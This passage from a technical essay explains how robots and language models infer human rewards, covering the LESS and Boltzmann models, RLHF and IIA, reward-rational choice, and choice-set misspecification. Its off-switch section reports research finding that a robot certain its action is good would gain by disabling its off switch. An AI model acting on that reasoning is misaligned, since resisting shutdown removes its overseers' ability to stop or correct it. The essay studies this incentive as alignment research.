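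An online experiment with 80 people, three of whom were excluded for failing an attention check, compared LESS with the Boltzmann model. Participants chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw an equally short path on each side, plus a worse one through the obstacle that served as the attention check, and 47.5% of this group went left. The other group saw two additional paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original one, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%.

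The result is clear evidence against the Boltzmann prediction and is statistically compatible with LESS, but it isn't precise enough to confirm LESS. The second group had only 37 people, so 41% means 15 of them, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The copies may have drawn some people away from the left, but far fewer than the Boltzmann model predicts. Among the three right-hand paths, participants tended to prefer the one that ran furthest along the edge of the grid, which neither model predicted. Choosing a path on a small grid, with all the options in view, is also much easier than giving a demonstration with a robot arm.

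### What crowding does to the inferred reward

Near-copies mainly affect a learner by making it give some choices too much weight and others too little. In the four-route example, suppose one candidate reward function gives the left route 1 point and the right routes 0, and another does the reverse. Each starts at 50% probability, and β is 1. If the person goes left, a Boltzmann learner raises the probability of "prefers left" to 81%. If she takes one of the right routes, it raises "prefers right" to only 63%, even though she has shown an equally strong preference. LESS gives 73% in both cases.

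Bobu and colleagues describe this as over-learning from demonstrations in sparse regions and under-learning from those in crowded ones. A demonstration in a crowded region has many neighbours that are almost as good under the same reward function. Each neighbour adds to the denominator of the choice formula, which lowers the probability of the demonstration the person gave.

The simulations used demonstrations on a grid with two objects that the simulated person might want to approach or avoid. There were 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the Boltzmann model. The learner then inferred the reward using each model. For both kinds of demonstrator, it gave the true reward a higher probability when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not which model is right for people. The study's only evidence on that question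 comes from its online experiment.

The Boltzmann model did better than LESS on one set of simulated demonstrations, but only by luck. Two of the trajectories passed close to the lower object and lay in a crowded region, while the others kept clear of both objects and lay in a sparse one. The Boltzmann learner largely ignored the first two and concluded, confidently and correctly, that the person wanted to avoid both objects. LESS took them into account and was split between that explanation and one in which only the upper object mattered. If the two unrepresentative trajectories had been in the sparse region, the Boltzmann learner would have been just as confident in the wrong answer.

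LESS depends on the robot having the features people use to judge similarity. Bobu and colleagues found that LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model when simulated people also grouped trajectories by average position, which the robot didn't take into account. They advise taking this result "with a grain of salt", because if a hidden feature made all the options seem different to a person, she would choose much as the Boltzmann model predicts.

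### The robot-arm study

With a real robot arm, the learner must approximate the formula's sum with a sample of trajectories. By chance, the sample will be crowded in some places and sparse in others, and a Boltzmann learner is sensitive to this unevenness. Bobu and colleagues therefore expected LESS to give more consistent answers from one sample to the next.

The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. The researchers couldn't measure accuracy because they didn't know people's true reward functions, so they measured consistency by repeating each inference with ten different samples and comparing the posteriors.

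When the learner inferred a reward from one demonstration at a time, LESS was more consistent in the laptop task with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared with 300 or 1,000. LESS also did better in the table task. But in the task of avoiding the person's body, the two models differed only with samples of 1,000.

The result reversed when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations to infer one shared reward. LESS was now less consistent than the Boltzmann model, at least with small samples, probably because of the same over-learning as before. Whichever sample the learner draws, a few of the 12 demonstrations will usually fall in a sparse region of it. Those few dominate the Boltzmann inference every time, so it keeps giving the same answer.

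Consistency is a weak test, since a learner that ignored the demonstrations would be perfectly consistent. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the Boltzmann model is better when there are many varied demonstrations. The arm study gives a practical reason to use LESS when there is one demonstration and little time for sampling, but it doesn't show that the rewards LESS inferred were closer to what people wanted.

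### Decoys

An option sometimes helps a similar one, although in all of these repairs similar options compete with each other. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) studied choices with a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others (the target) but not clearly worse than the target's competitor. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but adding it can make the target more popular.

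*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky. They offered one group a choice between six dollars and a nice pen, and 64% took the money. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share who took the nice pen rose from 36% to 46%, and the share who took the money fell to 52%.

Luce's rule would have kept the ratio at 64 to 36. LESS would do worse, because it lowers the nice pen's share when a similar pen is added. Random errors that depend on each other can't explain the result either. If people take whichever option has the highest total, adding an option can make them stop choosing the nice pen but can never make them start choosing it. The attribute rule has the same limitation, since Gul and colleagues prove that each attribute rule can be reproduced by some kind of random error.

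A learner that assumed Luce's rule would misread the second group. With the reward scaled so that β is 1, it would infer from the first group's choices that the money is worth 0.58 more than the nice pen. In the second group, a pen that almost nobody wanted would reduce the inferred difference to 0.12.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common the effect is, and the evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists studies that found it in gambles, perceptual judgements, planned movements, animals and slime mould, but also cites two teams who doubt that it is robust in consumer choices. In *Attraction to similar options*, people chose the target only 52% of the time on average, when chance would give 50%, but individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Of the 38 people in one experiment, seven differed reliably from chance, and two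 of those seven avoided the target.

A correction for the average person would therefore achieve little, and it would go in the wrong direction for some people. If a designer controls the options, it is easier to avoid showing an option next to an inferior version of itself. This isn't possible with demonstrations, because the person thinks up the alternatives herself.

### Near-copies in language-model training

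Developers of chatbots commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The reward model normally uses the choice formula, so it also relies on Luce's axiom. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that this can cause problems. They argue that the axiom suits text badly because almost any message has others that mean practically the same.

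Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and that nobody cares about the differences within a kind. If people are offered one answer of each kind, they split 60 to 40, and the reward model correctly scores the popular kind higher. If they are offered two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the 60% divide evenly between the first two, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40%. To match these figures, the reward model has to score the unpopular kind higher, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. More data won't correct this, because the formula already fits the choices perfectly.

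The chatbot that generates the answers can cause this just by producing the popular kind most of the time. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, the model did so 80% of the time before any feedback, so most choice sets contained several popular answers that split the vote. By their formula, with four answers in each set, such a model will end up producing almost only the unpopular kind unless at least 66% of people prefer the popular one.

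The researchers also tested this with real language models, on the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and its successor GPT-4 a more informative one. In place of human judges, they had GPT-4 choose among the answers, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs, with one answer from each source, agreed with the judge on about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, agreed on fewer than half. It tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher, although the judge still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. Because the experiment used a single prompt and an artificial judge, it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the problem occurs with real annotators.

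Standard RLHF avoids the reversal when judges compare only two options at a time. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have flaws of its own. In their own example, the reversal remains if the chosen answer is simply counted as beating each of the others. A judge who picks one of the three GPT-4 answers adds one win over the GPT-3.5 answer, while a judge who picks the GPT-3.5 answer adds three wins over GPT-4 answers. If judges pick a GPT-4 answer 70 times and the GPT-3.5 answer 30 times, GPT-4 gets 70 wins and GPT-3.5 gets 90, so the reward model still wrongly scores the GPT-3.5 answer higher. Asking judges to rank all four answers would work here, because every ranking compares each GPT-4 answer with the GPT-3.5 answer, and the GPT-4 answer wins 70% of the time.

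Some training methods fail even when each choice is between only two options. *Inclusive learning* aims for a chatbot whose answers reflect the spread of opinion, and uses the chatbot's own probability of producing a message in place of a separate reward. Suppose people prefer one kind of message to another 60 to 40. Each message of the first kind should then be 1.5 times as probable as each message of the second. If there are 10 ways to phrase the first kind and 100 ways to phrase the second, the chatbot will produce the first kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

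*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF favours one of two responses but switches to the other when a third is added. The paper calls this a violation of IIA, but it uses the term differently from Xu and colleagues, who complain that RLHF assumes IIA. They mean Luce's axiom, which is about how likely a person is to choose each option. *Jackpot!* uses the version from voting theory, which says that a group's choice between two responses shouldn't change because of a third. A reward model can satisfy the first and still violate the second, because it can fit a fixed ratio to whatever choices it gets, and those choices change with the options on offer.

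## The options and the grounding for each kind of behaviour

A learner needs a choice set and a grounding function to apply the choice formula to a particular kind of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues specify both for nine kinds.

| Behaviour | Options | Grounding | What one choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Each stands for itself | The chosen one has the higher reward |
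| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | Each stands for itself | Few trajectories are much better than this one |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly by the push | This push improves the trajectory more than others would |
| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and her edited version | Each stands for itself | The edited version is better |
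| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Halt here until the end, or carry on | Halting is better than carrying on |
| Language | Every instruction she could have given | An equal chance of each trajectory that fits the words | Trajectories that fit these words are good on average |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function she could have written | What the robot would do with it in the training environment | The written reward leads to good behaviour there |
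| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she expected | Whether the robot did better than she expected |
| State of the world | Every state she could have left behind | An equal chance of each past that ends in that state | The pasts that lead here suited her |

Comparisons and demonstrations need little explanation, because the options are already trajectories. A push is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and halfway along its path someone pushes it 4 cm to the left. Reading the push as a change to that moment alone would put a spike in the path, so the grounding function picks the trajectory that passes through the new point, keeps the same start and finish, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. Its measure of closeness penalises sudden changes between neighbouring points. If the path has five points and the function minimises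 the sum of the squared changes in displacement from each point to the next, the points move by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 cm. Since all the corrected paths end in the same place, a push gives no information about the goal.

The options include every push she could have given, so the learner can also infer that 8 cm would probably have been too far. Larian and colleagues use a smaller choice set for corrections, containing only the original trajectory and the corrected one. With that set, a push of 4 cm is compatible with her wanting 8 cm. Jeon and colleagues use the smaller set for improvements, where the person supplies a whole new trajectory.

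Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations, which is a reason not to treat a trainer's +1 or −1 as the reward itself. A trainer who praises a robot for reaching the door on its first day may punish it for the same walk a month later if she then expects it to close the door as well. The grounding in the table allows for this, but the learner can't observe what she expected, so it has to estimate it.

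### Demonstrations when luck plays a part

Treating a demonstration as a choice among whole trajectories works when the person controls everything that happens. Suppose instead that she can drive a robot over a safe bridge, for a reward of 5, or over thin ice that holds one time in ten. Crossing the ice successfully earns 10 and falling in earns 0, so trying it is worth 1 on average, and a sensible person nearly always takes the bridge. But the choice formula, applied to the three possible trajectories with β = 1, gives the successful ice crossing a probability of 99%, because it treats the outcome as part of her choice. Weighting each trajectory by its chance of happening only lowers this to 94%. A learner that watches her take the bridge would wrongly conclude that crossing the ice successfully is worth little to her.

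The solution is to model her as choosing one action at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir did. The probability of an action then depends on its *Q-value*, another name for its optimal value:

P(action | state, r) ∝ exp(β · Q(state, action))

The bridge has a Q-value of 5 and the ice has a Q-value of 1, so she takes the bridge 98% of the time. Jeon et al. mention this rule as a variant, and Larian et al. and Baur et al. use it for demonstrations.

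Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that an expert doesn't know which state will follow her action, so the learner shouldn't treat the outcome as part of her choice. They use a version that Ziebart and two colleagues introduced in 2010, which also assumes her later actions will be noisy. It defines a state's value as the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over her actions there. If three routes are equally good and two share their first turn, this raises the value of the shared turn by ln 2, so each route gets a probability of one third, as in the whole-route model from 2008. The two models always agree when the current state and action determine the next state.

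### Switching off as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or press the off switch. Switching off is worth 0 to her, and the robot is unsure what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. If the person always presses the switch when the action is bad and never when it is good, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average. If she makes mistakes, with a rationality coefficient of 0.1, she lets a good action go ahead 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. Waiting is then still worth 3.3, and a press raises the probability that the action is bad from 40% to 64%. A lightning strike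 that cut the power would not be evidence about whether the action is good, because lightning is equally likely either way.

A robot certain that the action was worth +10 would expect only 7.3 from waiting for the same fallible person, so it would do better to disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies becomes less useful. They also point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

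Jeon and colleagues extend this single decision to a choice between two whole trajectories, one in which the robot halts and one in which it carries on. The two are identical up to the press, so the rewards for that part cancel, and the press is evidence only about what would have happened next. This can mislead the learner. If a robot scratches the floor all the way across a room and its owner switches it off at the door, the learner concludes that she didn't want it to leave the room.

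Baur and colleagues model a press as a reaction to what the robot has already done. At each step, they add up the reward it has lost so far by failing to act optimally, with an optional discount for older losses. The probability of a press is then

1 − exp(−λ · accumulated loss)

where λ measures how unforgiving the person is. If λ is 0.1 and the robot loses 2 points at every step without any discount, the probability of a press is 18% at the first step, 33% at the second if she hasn't pressed yet, and 45% at the third. This model explains the scratched floor better, but it has trouble with emergencies. A robot rolling towards a staircase has lost very little while it can still turn round, so the model makes a press unlikely just when a sensible owner would reach for the switch. Both teams simulated the people in their experiments, so the results don't show which model is closer to how people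 use off switches.

Larian and colleagues prove that, under the forward-looking model, a press gives information only about features that occur on the trajectory the robot was following. Stopping a robot on its way to the stairs, for example, gives no information about a rug in another room. A well-timed press can still be very informative. When they drew feedback at random in a grid world with lava, the learner did better with stops than with comparisons. The stops were concentrated just before the lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

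### Instructions and their unsaid alternatives

A robot beside a lake can stay where it is, walk round to the far side or wade across. Its owner says, "Do not go into the water." Standing still would obey this instruction, but Jeon and colleagues point out that she would presumably have told the robot to do nothing if she had wanted that.

Suppose the learner considers two reward functions. Under "stay put", standing still is worth 2, and walking round and wading are each worth 0. Under "get across dry", walking round is worth 2, standing still is worth 0 and wading is worth −2. An instruction's reward is the average reward of the trajectories that fit it.

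| Instruction | Trajectories that fit it | Reward under "stay put" | Reward under "get across dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | Stand still, walk round | 1 | 1 |
| "Stay where you are" | Stand still | 2 | 0 |
| "Go to the other side" | Walk round, wade | 0 | 0 |

The instruction she gave has the same reward under both candidates, so all the evidence comes from the instructions she didn't give. With β = 1, an owner who wants the robot to stay put says "Do not go into the water" 24% of the time, because "Stay where you are" suits her better. An owner who wants the robot to get across gives that instruction 58% of the time. If both candidates start at 50%, the posterior on "get across dry" is 70%, and the robot should walk round the lake. If "Stay where you are" isn't among the options, the posterior stays at 50%.

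This is an example of *pragmatic* reasoning, in which a listener works out what someone means by considering what else they could have said. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes the three layers of the *rational speech acts* model, a standard account of such reasoning. A literal listener treats every state of the world that fits the words as equally likely. A speaker chooses her words with that listener in mind, using an exponential choice rule. A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of Alice saying that she ate some of the cookies. Her statement would be literally true even if she had eaten all of them, but "all" would then have been more precise, so her listener infers that some are left.

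In the rational speech acts model, the uniform grounding corresponds to the literal listener, the choice formula to the speaker, and the robot's inference to the pragmatic listener. Jeon and colleagues call the two models equivalent because they share this structure, but their speakers have different aims. The usual speaker in the rational speech acts model tries to make the listener as certain as possible of the truth, while the robot's owner tries to get good behaviour from the robot.

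The difference matters because someone who only wants good behaviour may say things that aren't true. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated an expert telling a beginner which mushrooms to pick. When the expert cared only about the patch in front of them, she often named a particular mushroom or exaggerated the value of one of its features. When she also considered patches the beginner would visit later, she gave accurate descriptions. A listener who overestimated how far ahead she was thinking did worse than one who took her literally. Inferring how far ahead she was thinking, along with her reward function, reduced this risk. *How to talk so AI will learn*, by the same researchers, reported an online experiment in which their speaker model predicted participants' choice of words and the pragmatic listener could recover participants'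 reward functions.

The uniform grounding is also too simple for some sentences. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper noted that "prefer to avoid water" makes some trajectories more suitable than others without ruling any out. Jeon and colleagues do allow for other distributions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) goes further and models people as choosing words partly to get the right action and partly to describe what they value. A remark such as "I can't stand mud" seems mostly to describe what the speaker values.

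### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) also interpret hand-written reward functions pragmatically. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function works well on training maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never thought about.

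The options are the reward functions she could have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it would produce on the training maps. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a function if this behaviour is good by her true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward in training)

Suppose the learner is comparing two candidates for the true reward function, identical except that one subtracts 10 points for lava. The training maps contain no lava, so whatever reward function the designer writes, the robot's behaviour in training scores the same under both candidates. Both therefore make her choice equally likely, so the learner's probabilities for them don't change, and the lack of a lava penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless. Her penalty for grass did affect the robot's behaviour in training, so it is evidence about the true reward.

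The exact calculation requires working out what the robot would do under every reward function the designer could have written. One approximation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. A higher β means the learner trusts the designer more, so it acts as if it had seen more demonstrations.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward function can still enter the lava, because maximising expected reward amounts to treating the average of the plausible reward functions as the true one. The researchers therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible functions. This requires a common reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't affect the inference but can change which function gives the worst score. In preliminary tests, the robot's average behaviour in training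 worked best as the reference point.

On test maps with 5% lava, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw sensor readings. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The experimenters generated the reward functions themselves in all these tests, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the model assumes. Planning for the worst case would also make the robot just as cautious around something unexpected but good, such as a pot of gold.

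### What people leave behind

People can reveal their preferences without trying to communicate anything. If a robot arrives in a room where someone has been walking around and finds a fragile vase still intact in the middle of the floor, it can infer that she took care not to break it. Shah and colleagues formalise this by considering every past that could have led to the current state:

P(state | r) = Σ P(past | r)

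The sum covers all histories that end in the state. The learner needs a model of how the environment works, because without one it can't determine whether a person caused what it observes.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds and compared it with robots that avoid changing things. Both approaches protected the vase. In another world, the robot found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred that the owner wanted apples, and picked more, while the change-averse robots did nothing. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that it should put the other battery in the train when necessary, although it couldn't tell whether the owner wanted a working train or just disliked batteries.

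The method failed when the vase was far from any route the owner would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence either way, and the robot broke it. Surprisingly, the robot spared this vase if it didn't know where she had started. It then had to consider pasts in which she would have passed close to the vase, so its survival was evidence that she cared.

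The result also depends on how long the learner thinks the person has been there. If it overestimates this time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But the learner underestimates how much the person wants things done, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. The method also misses preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as Shah and colleagues' example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

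*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-coded model of the environment with neural networks that learn to simulate backwards from the observed state. The method achieved fairly good results in simulated robotics tasks with only a few observed states. The paper cautions that information from observed states can't fully replace other kinds of feedback.

Jeon and colleagues had to change Shah and colleagues' formula to fit their framework. The original adds up the probabilities of the separate pasts that lead to a state, while the modified version averages the rewards of those pasts and then applies the exponential to the average. Suppose there are two ways to leave a room tidy, one worth 4 to the owner and one worth −4 because it wastes her whole afternoon. There is one way to leave it untidy, worth 0. With β = 1, the original method gives a tidy room a probability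 of 98%, because she would tidy it the good way. The modified method gives it 50%, because 4 and −4 average to 0, the same as the reward for leaving it untidy. The original seems more sensible here, since the existence of a bad way to tidy a room shouldn't make people much less likely to tidy it.

### Does the framework only relabel earlier methods?

Jeon and colleagues also had to reinterpret improvements to fit them into the framework. The original method treated the person's improved trajectory as a demonstration and took a small step towards a reward function that would explain it, while Jeon and colleagues treat it as a comparison with the robot's own trajectory. Such changes raise the question of whether the framework unifies the earlier methods or only describes them in new terms, sometimes inaccurately.

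The definition is also easy to satisfy. Suppose someone kicks a robot. The kick could stand for halting, for moving a metre to the left, or for doing anything other than what the robot was about to do. Each of these groundings makes the kick a reward-rational choice, but they lead to different inferences about the reward, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

The definition excludes even less if the grounding can depend on the reward function. Q-values already use a grounding that does, because the best way to continue after an action depends on what the person wants. With such a grounding, we can give an option any expected reward between those of the best and worst trajectories by mixing the two in the right proportions. With a large enough β, the formula could reproduce any pattern of choices in which every option has some chance of being chosen.

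A behaviour may fit the framework and still tell us nothing about the reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists options and groundings for six kinds of feedback, including ratings. The options for a rating are the possible scores, and they all have the same grounding, the trajectory that the person is rating. If we put this directly into the choice formula, every score is equally likely under any reward function, so a rating provides no information. Baur and colleagues use a separate model for ratings, in which the score depends, with some noise, on which of several thresholds the trajectory's reward passes.

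The NeurIPS reviewers had similar doubts. One complained that the best formalisms, like the periodic table, reveal something new, while this one had produced no new method. Another asked what researchers could now do or think about that they couldn't before, and noted that some of the conversions are inefficient, such as considering every trajectory that fits a sentence. A third pointed out that the framework ignored how much effort each kind of feedback takes.

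Jeon and colleagues present the framework partly as a way to model kinds of feedback that nobody has modelled yet. For example, a robot could ask someone to pick the best ten-second stretch of a long trajectory. The options are all the ten-second stretches, the grounding maps each stretch to itself, and the choice formula gives the probability of each choice under a given reward function. In response to the reviews, they added experiments and analyses, which persuaded the reviewer who had asked for a periodic table to recommend acceptance. The final assessment was that the paper improves the understanding of how to compare existing kinds of feedback, and that its model of how people choose *between* kinds of feedback is novel and useful.

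The objection is largely right about the individual methods, most of which worked before anyone called them reward-rational choices. The framework is more useful for comparing them. Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons can give more information than a stop, and their proof depends on expressing both as choices between trajectories. The framework also makes assumptions explicit enough to test. For example, once researchers have chosen the options and grounding for an off switch, they can check whether people press it because of what the robot has done or because of what it is about to do.

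## When the assumed options differ from those the person considered

When the owner sent her robot round the rug (B), the learner took this as evidence that she wants to protect it, because it assumed that the alternative was going over the rug (A). Suppose she still picks B and β is still 1, but the learner assumes a different alternative. For two options, the choice formula becomes:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of the alternative − reward of B))

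B is worth 2 under r1 (protect the rug) and 1 under r2 (be quick), and each starts at 50%.

| Assumed alternative | Its reward under r1 and r2 | P(B) under r1 | P(B) under r2 | Posterior on r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going over the rug (A) | 0 and 2 | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 | 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27 | 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77 |
| Stopping | 1 and 0 | 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 | 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 | 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.73) = 0.50 |
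| A wide detour | 4 and −1 | 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12 | 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88) = 0.12 |

If stopping was the robot's only alternative, B is one point better under both candidates, so the choice gives no information about which is right. An owner who cared about the rug would normally have picked the detour, which keeps the robot well clear of it, so not picking the detour is evidence against r1. This inference is sound if she knew about the detour. If she didn't, and she does want to protect the rug, the learner assigns 88% probability to the wrong reward function, and nothing in her behaviour reveals the mistake.

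### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman, Shah and Dragan illustrate the problem with a shopping trip in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper pack in plain packaging that holds more peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

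They sort such errors by how the robot's assumed set of options relates to the person's real set, and by whether the best option across both sets, judged by her true reward, was available to her. They tested each class in simulation. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so it can be negative.

| Class | Robot's assumed set | Does the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Robot's confidence |
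|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of her options | Yes | 0.04 | Usually too high |
| A2 | All of her options and others | Yes | −0.04 | Usually too low |
| A3 | Some of her options and others | Yes | −0.001 | Usually too high |
| B2 | All of her options and others | No | 0.23 | Usually too low |
| B3 | Some of her options and others | No | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

There is no class B1, because if the person has all the robot's options, the best of them is available to her too. The classification also leaves out cases where she chooses something outside the robot's set of options. The robot can then detect that its set is wrong and fall back on a safe behaviour.

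The simulations used four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava. The robot started in one corner, and the true reward favoured reaching the opposite corner and penalised lava and every step. For each class and grid, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets, giving 24 cases per class. Both sets in each pair came from a pool of routes that would each be best under some reward function. The simulated person always picked the best route available to her, but the robot interpreted her choice with the Boltzmann model.

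The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors were too small to change what the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret. The worst, at 24.7, makes up half of the class's total, so another set of 24 cases could easily give a very different mean.

It is clearer why the disasters happen than how large they are on average. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route, but every other route in the set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long walks. This can't happen in B2 if she had at least two options, because the robot's set then includes the options she rejected.

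The rug example works in the same way. If the owner was choosing between A and B, a learner that compares B only with the detour gives r1 a probability of 12%. Adding A to the learner's set raises this to 31%, which is closer to the correct 77% but still far below it.

A single wrongly assumed option can also do harm in B2. On a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the place to finish. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When she demonstrated a long route through some lava, the robot inferred that she had rejected the lava-free one, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

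### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret is zero under certain conditions. Suppose a person would pick the same route from a large choice set and a small one. In the first case, she chooses from the large set and the robot assumes the small one. In the second, she chooses from the small set and the robot assumes the large one. The robot sees the same route both times. Its regret in the first case is what it would earn by assuming the large set minus what it earns by assuming the small one. In the second case the subtraction is reversed, so the two regrets add up to zero. If both cases are equally likely, and the same holds for every pair of sets, expected regret is zero. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other.

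The theorem's conditions are strong. It doesn't cover the shopper, because she would have bought different peanuts if she had noticed the cheap pack. It also requires the robot to be as likely to assume too few options as too many, but a robot that thinks people can demonstrate anything always assumes too many. And an average of zero still allows large losses in individual cases if equally large gains offset them.

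### Too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming large choice sets. In A2 the extra options helped slightly on average, and a larger set is more likely to include everything the person considered, which makes B3 less likely.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that at best she spills three quarters of the coffee. Suppose the robot is deciding whether she wants the cup upright or the coffee spilled, and assumes she could have given any demonstration. Most demonstrations would have spilled less, so it infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

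Suppose a person always picks her best option and the learner knows this. If the learner assumes options she didn't have, one of them may be better than her choice under her true reward function. The learner then rules that function out and can become certain of a wrong one. If the learner instead leaves out some of her real options but keeps the one she chose, at worst it learns nothing. Her choice was the best of all her options, so it is also the best of those that remain, and the learner never rules out the true reward function.

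The guarantee is weaker for a learner that allows for noise. Suppose the learner assumes the person had a single alternative, which is 1 point worse than her choice under the true reward function and 3 points worse under a false one. Her choice is more probable under the false function, so the learner's probability for the true one drops from 50% to 43%, even though she did have that alternative and was right to reject it.

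The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many options makes the learner overconfident and assuming too few makes it underconfident, while the grid simulations mostly showed the reverse. To see how both can happen, consider what an extra option x does to the choice formula. It multiplies the likelihood of each candidate reward function r by

1 − P(x | r, C with x added)

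which is the probability that someone with that reward function would have passed x over. If people choose perfectly and there are no ties, this factor is either 1 or 0, so an extra option either leaves a candidate alone or rules it out. With noise, the factor can be anything in between, and an extra option lowers the learner's confidence if it would have appealed mainly to someone with the leading reward function.

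Both effects are possible in the rug example. If the learner adds stopping to options A and B, the posterior on r1 falls from 0.77 to 0.73, because an owner who wants to protect the rug would stop 24% of the time and one in a hurry 9%. If the learner instead adds the option of dashing across the rug, worth −1 under r1 and 3 under r2, the posterior rises to 0.90.

Neither pattern always holds. The proof by Jonnavittula and Losey can fail if the learner starts with a strong favourite. A learner that gives one candidate a 98% probability and two others 1% each becomes less certain if it rules out the favourite. Removing options can't always raise confidence either. A robot that assumes the person had only one option learns nothing and keeps its prior. In the grid simulations that prior was uniform, the most uncertain belief possible, so removing options must eventually reduce confidence. Freedman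 and colleagues give no value for β, so it is hard to tell how much of their result is due to noise. In simulations by Jonnavittula and Losey that covered several values of β, learners that assumed too many options were still overconfident.

The grid results support assuming small sets more strongly than their authors' advice suggests. Assuming too few options worsened results by 0.04 on average. Assuming too many improved them by 0.04 if the person had the best option, but worsened them by 0.23 if she didn't, as is usual for someone struggling with a joystick. These differences are small compared with the variation between cases. Partial overlap did by far the most damage, and Jonnavittula and Losey don't analyse it.

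### Guessing what else the person could have done

People who are trying to teach a task well rarely demonstrate doing it badly, so a robot that waits for demonstrations to reveal their options may not see them all. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if β is 5 and rewards are scaled from 0 to 1, a person who can either tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

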